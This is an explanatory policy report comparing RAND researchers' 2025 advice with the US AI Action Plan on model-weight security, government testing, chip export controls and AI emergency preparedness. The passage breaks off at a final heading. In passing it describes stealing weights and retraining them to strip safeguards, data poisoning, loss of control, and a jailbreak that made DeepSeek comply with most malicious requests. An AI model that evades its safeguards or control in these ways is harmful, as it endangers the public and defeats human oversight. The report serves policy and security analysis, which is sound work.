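# RAND researchers' 2025 recommendations for the US AI Action Plan

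## What did the White House ask for, and what did RAND researchers send?

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan lists what federal agencies should do to keep the United States ahead in artificial intelligence, and covers matters including power lines for data centres, job training and the sale of AI chips abroad. About five months earlier, the White House had invited anyone to send in advice. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation best known for its work on defence, replied with advice on four subjects: AI security, government evaluation of AI models, export controls on chips, and preparation for AI emergencies.

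### From the executive order to the plan

President Donald Trump called for the plan in Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Three days earlier, Trump had revoked the main AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden, which told agencies to write safety standards and required developers of powerful systems to report to the government. Trump's order made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan. The president's assistant for science and technology, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser were to lead the work, according to the official summary in *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI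 and Digital Policy.

On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a request for information (RFI) inviting public comments on the AI Action Plan. It ran the consultation through NITRD, the government's coordination office for research on networking and information technology. OSTP asked which "priority policy actions" belonged in the plan, which was meant to strengthen America's lead and keep needless requirements from holding back private firms. The comment period closed on 15 March. NITRD removed duplicates, off-topic messages and confidential material, then published the remaining 10,068 responses on 24 April. In a later request, NITRD (2025) said officials would also use the responses to update the government's strategic plan for AI research.

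### What kind of document the plan is

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. These are divided into thirty headings, each with a paragraph or so of reasoning followed by a list of "recommended policy actions". One action directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, so advice from March about the institute and a line in the July plan about CAISI concern the same office.

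RAND's four subjects are spread across the plan's three pillars. Evaluation has one heading under innovation and another under international security. Secure data centres and AI incident response are under infrastructure, and chip controls are under international security.

The usual count of the actions is over 90, the figure Good Morning America (2025) gave. Curl sorted the actions by agency and counted roughly 125 to 150, depending on how one counts tasks that several agencies share.

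Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the plan. They held the three posts that the executive order had put in charge. Kratsios directed OSTP, Sacks advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, and Rubio, the secretary of state, was also acting national security adviser. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists them as the authors. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* identifies Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter.

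The plan has no legal force of its own. It gives no agency new powers or money, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Its signatories describe its contents as "policy recommendations", and AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* points out that it is not an executive order. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, carries the label "enacted" and the date of publication, which could easily lead a reader to think the plan is legally binding. The president's approval does give the plan weight. In the White House press release (2025), Rubio said that the goals "set expectations" for the federal government. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed much of the content but held that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did.

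Trump signed three of those orders, which bind federal agencies, on the day the plan was published. They dealt with the export of American AI products, permits for data centres, and political neutrality in the AI models that the government buys. None was mainly about protecting models from theft, testing them for dangers, restricting chip sales or preparing for emergencies, so the administration began with only recommendations on RAND's subjects.

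### RAND and its advice

RAND is based in Santa Monica, California. It grew out of a research project for the US Air Force in the 1940s, and government agencies still pay for much of its work. Much of its research on advanced AI comes from its Global and Emerging Risks division, which in early 2025 included a Technology and Security Policy Center.

A search found neither the text of the RAND submissions nor a reliable summary of it. It is therefore unclear who wrote them, when they were written, how long they were, and whether they represented the views of RAND or only those of the researchers who signed them. Responses to the consultation were due by 15 March 2025, and OSTP allowed 15 pages for each, as CAIDP noted.

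Of the four subjects, AI security is largely about guarding model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. Government evaluation means that government experts test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. Here the goods are AI chips and the machines that make them, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Preparation for AI emergencies covers, among other things, loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately direct, correct or stop an AI system.

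RAND researchers also wrote about these matters outside the consultation. In the 61-page *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) too wanted governments to help protect model weights. Such work is good evidence of what some people at RAND thought that year, but its views are those of the people who wrote it, and the submissions may not have included the same recommendations.

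### How common such advice was

The best overview of the 10,068 responses is *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that also submitted its own recommendations. IFP used AI to extract every recommendation and sort the results by topic. About 93% of the responses came from individuals. Most of these were very short, hostile and without policy content, and around 95% of them were about AI and copyright, often its effects on artists. IFP therefore singled out the 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain usable ideas, and it counted 4,784 separate recommendations.

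| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

The table includes only those of the 20 topics for which IFP gave figures. A recommendation could have more than one topic, so the rows overlap. It is a coincidence that security has 721 recommendations and 721 organisations wrote in. A machine extracted the recommendations, so small differences between rows mean little.

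RAND's subjects were well represented among the recommendations, though unevenly. On security, IFP found calls for standards that AI companies should meet to protect their systems, and for research on protecting model weights. The recommendations on evidence of risks included a well-funded government team to test models, a system for reporting incidents, and plans for what the government would do if the evidence of danger grew. Export controls drew far fewer comments, and only about 1% of all recommendations mentioned BIS. But IFP also found that think tanks concentrated on security and export controls more than other organisations did, so RAND's choice of subjects was typical of a think tank.

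Several other organisations asked for much the same measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wrote on 14 March that the government should strengthen the AI Safety Institute, protect AI companies against theft and use export controls. The think tank Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), wanted tighter chip controls, better security at AI companies and more capacity in government to understand the risks. IFP's own submission, IFP (2025), overlapped only partly with RAND's recommendations. One of its six parts was on the capacity to run fast national-security tests on AI models, and another was on export controls and their enforcement. The other four dealt with data centres, open-source AI, research and recruiting talent.

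Similar advice also came from within the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, focused on national-security testing, export controls, security at AI companies and energy supply, according to Wikipedia. RAND also covered three of these four subjects. Anthropic was something of an exception among the leading developers, which, according to IFP's analysis, tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement and to avoid evidence of risks.

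After the plan's release, Anthropic stated that many of its recommendations reflected the company's response to the RFI. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, listed priorities that the plan incorporates from the institute's submission and other research, including chip controls and AI security. Both may well be right, but when a dozen organisations ask for the same policy, the plan's text cannot show whose submission made the difference, or whether officials already intended to adopt it.

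### Judgments of the plan as a whole

Reviewers disagreed about how much the plan addresses the dangers of AI. According to Wikipedia, *MIT Technology Review* found it mostly devoid of anything that would make AI safer. Lawyers at the firm Steptoe thought the administration was concerned about a range of AI safety issues but avoided the phrase "AI safety". The table of contents supports Steptoe's view, with headings on the interpretability and control of AI systems, evaluations, incident response and the national security risks of frontier models. A RAND primer for biosecurity researchers similarly describes continuity with the Biden administration's policy on biological threats, despite a new emphasis on opportunity.

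A more practical criticism, that the plan does not say who will do the work, is only partly right. Of the 17 actions under the first four headings, ten have a named lead, such as OSTP or the Department of Defense, and seven have none. One of the seven, on intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects, is assigned jointly to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and OSTP, with nobody in charge. None of the 17 has a deadline or a budget.

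The stronger criticisms concern resources and decisions. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, noted that the plan gives large tasks to the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, even though the same administration had cancelled more than 1,600 of its active grants. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations praised the plan's attention to risks from frontier models but found it unclear what would happen if a test showed that a model had crossed a danger threshold. They also found few specifics on how the government would stop rivals from stealing models.

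Mazarr and Agachi later concluded in a RAND paper that the plan falls short of a national strategy. They were judging the plan as a whole, which could still contain many of the specific measures RAND researchers wanted.

### Three grades for comparing the advice with the plan

To compare advice and plan point by point takes a scale, and three grades are enough:

- **Adopted**: the plan assigns the same action to the government.
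- **Partly adopted**: the plan assigns a weaker or narrower action, or only asks an agency to explore the idea.
- **Absent**: the plan contains nothing on the point.

The middle grade, "partly adopted", matters most in practice because so much of the plan's language is tentative. For example, researchers at IAPS noticed that the plan calls only for "exploration" of technology to verify where AI chips are. A recommendation that the government require such technology would be graded "partly adopted". The grades apply to the plan's wording in July 2025, so a recommendation can count as adopted even if no agency ever carried it out.

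## What did they propose for securing and testing advanced AI, and what did the plan adopt?

Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons, so the theft can endanger the public as well as cost the developer money. The submissions are missing, so the best guide to the thinking behind them is RAND researchers' published work, beginning with a long technical report from 2024.

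### How thieves could reach the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues tried to work out what a developer must do to protect its weights from attackers of different strengths. Most of the authors worked at RAND. One author, Dan Lahav, heads a security company now called Irregular. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, co-wrote an interim version in 2023.

The authors identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, begins with unauthorised code, where an attacker exploits a software flaw that the developer has failed to patch or a "zero-day", for which no patch exists yet. The next category is the misuse of passwords and other credentials. An intelligence service can also use routes that involve little hacking, such as bribing or blackmailing an engineer,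 breaking into a building, or tampering with equipment before delivery. Even excellent encryption may not protect the weights from an employee who has permission to decrypt them.

The authors then estimated how feasible each route was for five kinds of attacker. According to the company Irregular's own summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, these range from opportunistic criminals to states with vast resources. Each security level corresponds to one kind of attacker. A developer at level 3, for example, should be able to stop a criminal syndicate.

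| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
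| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At the lowest security level, a developer needs little beyond ordinary office security, such as current software and filters for malicious email. Near the highest level, the model's weights sit on isolated networks, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. If the weights fill one terabyte and the only line out carries 100 kilobytes a second, even a thief who controlled every machine inside would need almost four months to send them out, which gives security staff time to notice.

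The same arithmetic shows why the top level is so hard to reach for a company with customers. A service that sends out 200 megabytes of answers a second has enough bandwidth to send out the whole file in under an hour and a half. CSET also noted that it is hard to protect a model while many untrusted people are using it. Its researchers thought that even developing the option to defend some weights against states could take years, and they wanted CAISI and the intelligence agencies, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), to start exploring how to do it.

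Nevo and colleagues recommended several steps that developers could take immediately: keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer employees access, watching for insider threats and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. They expected developers to need help from the government's security agencies to reach the highest security level. The levels are preliminary benchmarks and the feasibility estimates rest largely on expert judgment, so both are better for comparing defences than for predicting whether a given company's weights will be stolen.

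A rival might also want more than a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, extends the method to the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are harder to protect because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. RAND found 44 attack vectors and again proposed five security levels. It was fairly optimistic about the lower levels, whose measures resemble what RAND thinks most frontier developers may already be doing.

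### Why companies might do too little

When an AI model is stolen, its developer suffers only part of the harm. The developer loses some of its lead over competitors, but if a foreign agency uses the model to attack hospitals or power grids, other people are hurt. Strict security also costs money and slows research, and a company that adopts it alone may fall behind.

Many developers have nevertheless made security commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes policies under which developers protect a model's weights more strongly as the model approaches a dangerous level of ability. But each developer writes its own policy and can change it.

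RAND researchers addressed this problem in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), published in October, after the plan's release. They studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They concluded that such a system needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, more firms left gaps in their security.

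They then compared four approaches for AI. The table reverses their scores for "minimizes industry burden," so "high" means a heavy burden.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
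| Self-regulation and voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

The first approach would require an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. High-risk developers would register their models, submit security plans and undergo inspections, including attempts by government experts to break in. A developer that failed could face penalties or have to suspend operations. Under the second approach, developers would have to meet security standards to be allowed to sell to federal agencies, so a company with no interest in government contracts could ignore them. Under the third, an industry body could publish the names of firms that broke its rules or withdraw their certificates. Under the fourth, which would impose no obligations, the government would share intelligence, help write standards and give developers more access to its penetration testing and staff vetting.

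Mitch and colleagues did not recommend one approach over the others. They thought the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and how far market incentives suffice. Strict standards may be worth the burden if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, while a lighter approach may be enough if the risks are more modest. Although these are judgments about systems that do not exist yet, only the first approach was credited with defending against states, so a government that relied on goodwill would give up that protection.

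### What the plan contains on security

The plan comes closest to RAND's concern in a single action under the heading on protecting commercial and government AI innovations. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies are to "collaborate" with leading American developers so that the companies can protect themselves against hackers, insiders and other threats. The action has no deadline or budget and requires nothing of the companies. It amounts to the fourth approach in Mitch and colleagues' comparison, which they rated lowest for security.

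LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, welcomed the plan's attention to protecting AI developers because it thinks AI labs are not currently equipped to keep China or other rivals from stealing their model weights. If so, the plan's passage on this looks thin, because it offers companies nothing in return for better security. IFP found that some organisations had asked for such an incentive in the consultation, for example by making good security a condition of federally subsidised energy for data centres.

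The plan is more demanding about data centres for military and intelligence use, which should be able to withstand the most capable state attackers, roughly RAND's level 5. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, are to create technical standards for these centres with industry. Federally funded research centres, several of which RAND runs, may also help. A second action is to advance agencies' use of classified computing. Again, the plan gives no dates or funding amounts.

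These standards would cover sites where the government runs AI on secret data. They would not cover commercial sites where companies train their next models, though that is where a thief would find the newest weights. The standards could still help indirectly, because an operator that learns to build a site that meets them for the military could use the same design for other customers willing to pay for it.

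The plan warns that attackers can sabotage an AI system by corrupting its training data, a method known as data poisoning. Its remedies again concern government systems. The Defense Department is to keep refining its AI guidance, and the director of national intelligence is to publish a standard for the intelligence agencies.

### What it takes to test a model

RAND's interest in government testing came partly from exercises about a future crisis. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players learned that China had begun a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. Then an American company that believed it had reached AGI asked for the government's support. Across six runs, players stressed that the US government needed to build the capacity to understand frontier AI at home and abroad. This result shows what players felt they lacked under pressure, which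 is weaker evidence than a study of how well testing works. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a RAND researcher's testimony (Mitre, 2025), also called for the government to experiment with the technology itself, on suitable networks and with enough computing power.

To test advanced AI, the government needs staff who can design tests, but it competes for them with companies that pay far more. Testers also need access to a model before its release, ideally including a version without safeguards, because safeguards can block answers the model is able to give. Some tests require classified information, so a company cannot safely judge, for example, whether its model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate.

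A national security evaluation typically runs like this:

1. The agency and the developer agree on access, confidentiality and timing.
2. Specialists describe a threat, for example a small group that wants to attack a water company but lacks the skill.
3. They turn the threat into tasks. For cyberattacks, a model might have to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
4. Testers run the model many times, give it useful tools and try different instructions. They may also try to get round its safeguards.
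5. They compare the results with those of older models, or of people working without AI.
6. They send their findings to the developer, which decides whether to add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead.

A test can most easily mislead at the fourth step. Completing the task clearly shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few attempts. LawAI described the science of evaluation as still in its infancy.

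### What the plan contains on testing

This part of the plan matches RAND's subject much more closely. CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with help from agencies that have relevant expertise. The plan names cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. CAISI is also to check AI from rival countries for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence. Several agencies should prioritize hiring leading researchers. Under a separate heading, the plan sets one of its few timetables, with CAISI convening federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods.

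The plan does not list loss of control among the risks to test for. It supports research on controlling AI systems under another heading, but this is different from testing a particular model before release.

The table grades the main measures that RAND's published work and the wider debate put forward.

| Measure | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Help developers prevent theft | Security agencies and CAISI "collaborate" with them | Adopted |
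| Standards for sites that can resist the strongest states | Agencies "create" them for military and intelligence use | Partly adopted |
| Protection against sabotage | Guidance and a standard for government systems | Partly adopted |
| Binding security rules for developers | Nothing | Absent |
| Government tests for cyber and weapons risks | CAISI "evaluates" frontier models | Adopted |
| Classified expertise in testing | CAISI works with national security agencies | Adopted |
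| More technical staff | Agencies "prioritize" recruitment | Adopted |
| Assured access before release | Partnership with developers, but no right of access | Partly adopted |
| Tests for loss of control | Research on control, but no such test | Partly adopted |

The plan is strongest where a measure asks something only of the government, though it was unclear whether the government could deliver. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* found that nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations involved the Commerce Department and predicted immense institutional challenges. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in 2024, while Britain had given the forerunner of its own institute an initial £100 million. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) urged the government to fund CAISI adequately and make it the lead agency on AI risks.

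### Why guard weights that others give away?

The plan also encourages open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and leaves the decision to publish to the developer. Critics can fairly ask why security agencies should help one company protect its weights while the same government encourages another to publish its own.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on open models without paying to train their own, and can inspect and run them on their own machines. These benefits are real, though NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that many of these organizations would use.

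One reply is that the two policies apply to different models. A company may publish a small model and keep its strongest one private, and good security prevents a thief from overriding that choice. This reply holds as long as the open models are clearly weaker. Once a published model is as useful for a cyberattack as a private one, guarding the private one still protects the company's investment but does much less for public safety.

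A second reply is to test open models with particular care before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. RAND researchers have found that developers rarely do so. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed a set of evaluation practices and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the practices they checked, and most met none. The researchers set the standard themselves, so a low score does not prove that a model is dangerous. But the results suggest that developers are making an irreversible decision with little evidence, and the plan does not require them to gather more.

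CAISI can test an open model without the developer's consent, but only after release. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone could already download. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

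### Voluntary testing and the order of June 2026

For closed models, CAISI depends on the developer's cooperation. A company can refuse, allow only a few days of testing, or withhold the version without safeguards. Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that companies are more open with a partner than with a regulator, and that they benefit from government expertise they cannot hire. OpenAI gave some evidence for this when it wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, that frontier developers had already worked with CAISI on evaluations before release.

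That record comes from developers willing to take part, and the arrangement offers no protection against any that refuse. CNAS proposed keeping testing voluntary for now but preparing a mandatory system in case the voluntary approach fails. This seems sensible, since such rules would be difficult to write during a crisis.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, partly meets RAND's recommendations. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. According to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order provides for classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a period in which the government can review a model before release. The firm called this the administration's first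 direct engagement with testing before release, but that overlooks CAISI's earlier work.

Responsibility now extends beyond the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026) lists the secretaries of the Treasury, War (the new name for Defense) and Homeland Security among the officials in charge of the benchmarks and the framework for developers. The order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to design that framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). It also gave testing binding instructions to agencies and a central role for an agency with classified expertise. The plan had secured none of these, nor a deadline, a year earlier.

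Participation remained voluntary for companies. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* cites a clause that bars using the order to require a licence or advance approval for a model. The government could therefore learn that a model was dangerous before its release and still have no power under the order to block the release.

California imposed firmer obligations on AI developers to guard against theft than the federal plan did. Its SB 53, enacted in September 2025, required large frontier developers to publish, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. The law did not set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply while remaining far below RAND's level 5.

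## What did they propose on chip export controls, and what did the government do?

A thief who copies a model's weights still needs powerful chips to run it, and a company that wants to train a rival model needs tens of thousands of them. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit how many of these chips Chinese companies can get.

### How the controls work

The US has limited sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2019 and sales of AI chips since 2022 (CNAS, 2025). BIS judges a chip mainly by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some lower-scoring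 chips that have high performance for their area. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, to stay below these limits.

The controls also apply to chips made in foreign factories. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, but US law covers them because TSMC uses American technology.

An exporter applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the exporter can show a strong reason for an exception, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale on its merits. In October 2023 BIS extended the presumption of denial to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS also began to require a licence for sales to any company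 with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, wherever the company operates.

### How chips reach China anyway

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Many other chips pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then a few large distributors, and then a scattered network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips, though they may not deliberately ignore warning signs.

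Inspections can also fail. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already left for China when inspectors arrived, and that the inspectors saw non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. The headquarters test should prevent this, but exporters could not be sure that the test still applied after BIS stopped enforcing a broader rule in May 2025. BIS did not confirm that it still applied until it issued guidance on 31 May 2026. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring welcomed the guidance for resolving an ambiguity.

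Renting chips avoids the need to move them. Engineers in Beijing can send code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. The controls dealt mainly with shipments, so renting was a large gap in them.

### From computing power to national advantage

With more chips, a developer can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers at once. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* called computing power a key bottleneck for every major AI company and noted that leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged the effect of the controls. Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because they are physical objects that officials can count and because only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, can make the best ones or the machines needed to produce them.

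RAND researcher Lennart Heim examined this reasoning in a January 2025 paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It explained the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier and could each buy around 50,000 advanced chips from 2025 to 2027, or more if approved companies ran the data centres under strict security conditions.

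Heim described computing power as a source of leverage. A middle-tier country that wanted a very large data centre would have to accept American security terms, probably by letting a company from the top tier build it. In principle, the United States could then keep its lead and manage the risks while still spreading useful technology. Heim was explaining the rule's reasoning and likely consequences, not listing RAND's demands.

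The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubted that the Framework would change as much as it seemed to, noting that most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States. It did expect the rule to restrict large clusters in the middle tier. RAND's researchers also disagreed among themselves about the competition. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* described it as a marathon, won by the country that puts AI to use most widely, rather than a sprint to artificial general intelligence. On that view, denying China chips for a few years matters less.

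IFP found that most of the export-control recommendations in the consultation were for stronger or more effective controls. Proposals included a much larger budget for BIS, limits on chips such as the H20, customer identity checks by cloud companies, location features in chips, and intelligence sharing. Some organisations wanted easier licensing for trusted partners. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further and asked the government to replace a "reactive, restrictive approach" with an export strategy that protected American market share and kept only targeted restrictions on adversaries.

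### What the plan contains on chips

The plan agrees in principle with those who wanted stricter controls. Its stated aim is to deny foreign adversaries access to advanced AI computing. The table grades the main requests in IFP's analysis, along with controls on chipmaking equipment.

| Request | What the plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Location features in chips | Agencies "explore" them with industry | Partly adopted |
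| Intelligence sharing on smuggling | A new joint effort by Commerce and the intelligence agencies | Adopted |
| Much larger BIS budget | Nothing | Absent |
| Limits on chips such as the H20 | Nothing | Absent |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Nothing | Absent |
| Closing gaps in equipment controls | New controls on sub-systems | Adopted |
| Coordination with allies | A diplomatic strategy, backed by threats | Adopted |
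| Easier exports for buyers with strong security | Support for selected export packages | Partly adopted |

The plan's equipment action concerns the components of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies restrict complete machines but leave many components uncontrolled, so a Chinese toolmaker can buy foreign components and build the machine itself. New controls would make this harder, provided that Japan and the Netherlands, which also have strong equipment industries, did not sell the components that American firms were barred from selling. The plan therefore provides for pressure on allies that "backfill" in this way, including secondary tariffs and the rule that extends US law to foreign products made with American technology.

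Location verification could make smuggling much harder to hide. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, a trusted server sends a request to a chip, the chip proves its identity in its reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The method does not work until the chip is installed, because a chip in a crate or warehouse cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald rated the method high on effectiveness and low on intrusiveness, and thought the government could introduce it within about a year. In September 2026 they still classed it as a method that nobody used to check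 exports.

The missing budget may matter more than any of these actions, because BIS needs staff to investigate leads from location checks and intelligence reports. Only Congress can approve the money. The administration later requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, more than double BIS's 2025 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald expected even that to be too little. They wanted exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking.

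The plan also contains a programme to sell American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, models, software and applications, and the government helps finance the ones it selects. The financing can include loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Every package must comply with export laws. The America First Policy Institute argued in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that such sales would create American jobs and make the country's AI the global default.

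Selling to friendly countries makes it harder to keep chips from rivals, though the two aims are compatible. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that chips can leak from each new data centre abroad, and that companies choose sites for cheap power and generous incentives, whatever the security risk. The export programme has also been slow to produce results. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on most of the plan's recommendations but listed international exports among the areas where work was unfinished.

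### From the Diffusion Framework to the H200

The administration had dropped the Diffusion Framework before it published the plan. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No full replacement followed, and exporters spent the next year and a half unsure which parts still applied.

Policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, as the stricter submissions had wanted. In July, about a week before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. A contributor to CSIS's *Experts React* objected that officials had changed the chip controls without fully reassessing the security risks.

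Enforcement became tougher for a time. On 28 July, five days after the plan's release, BIS announced a $95 million penalty on Cadence, which makes chip-design software. It was the agency's largest standalone penalty in two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement*. In late September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"*). Without such a rule, a blacklisted company can keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name.

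That rule lasted six weeks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, the administration suspended it until 9 November 2026, and China in return suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Rare earths are metals that many high-technology products need, and China dominates their supply. The deal showed that China could pressure the US to suspend export controls by restricting rare earths.

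In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a BIS rule of 15 January 2026 moved licence applications for such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that American buyers have enough supply, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The rule's text in the Federal Register also requires applicants to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

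These conditions may keep the chips from the Chinese military, but they do little to preserve the American lead in computing power, since a civilian company can use an H200 to train a frontier model. The chip's performance score is more than six times that of the H20, which many submissions had already described as too powerful to sell. Allowing its sale contradicted their advice more clearly than any of the government's other decisions on chips, and is hard to reconcile with the plan's own aim of denying adversaries advanced computing.

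### The rule of November 2026

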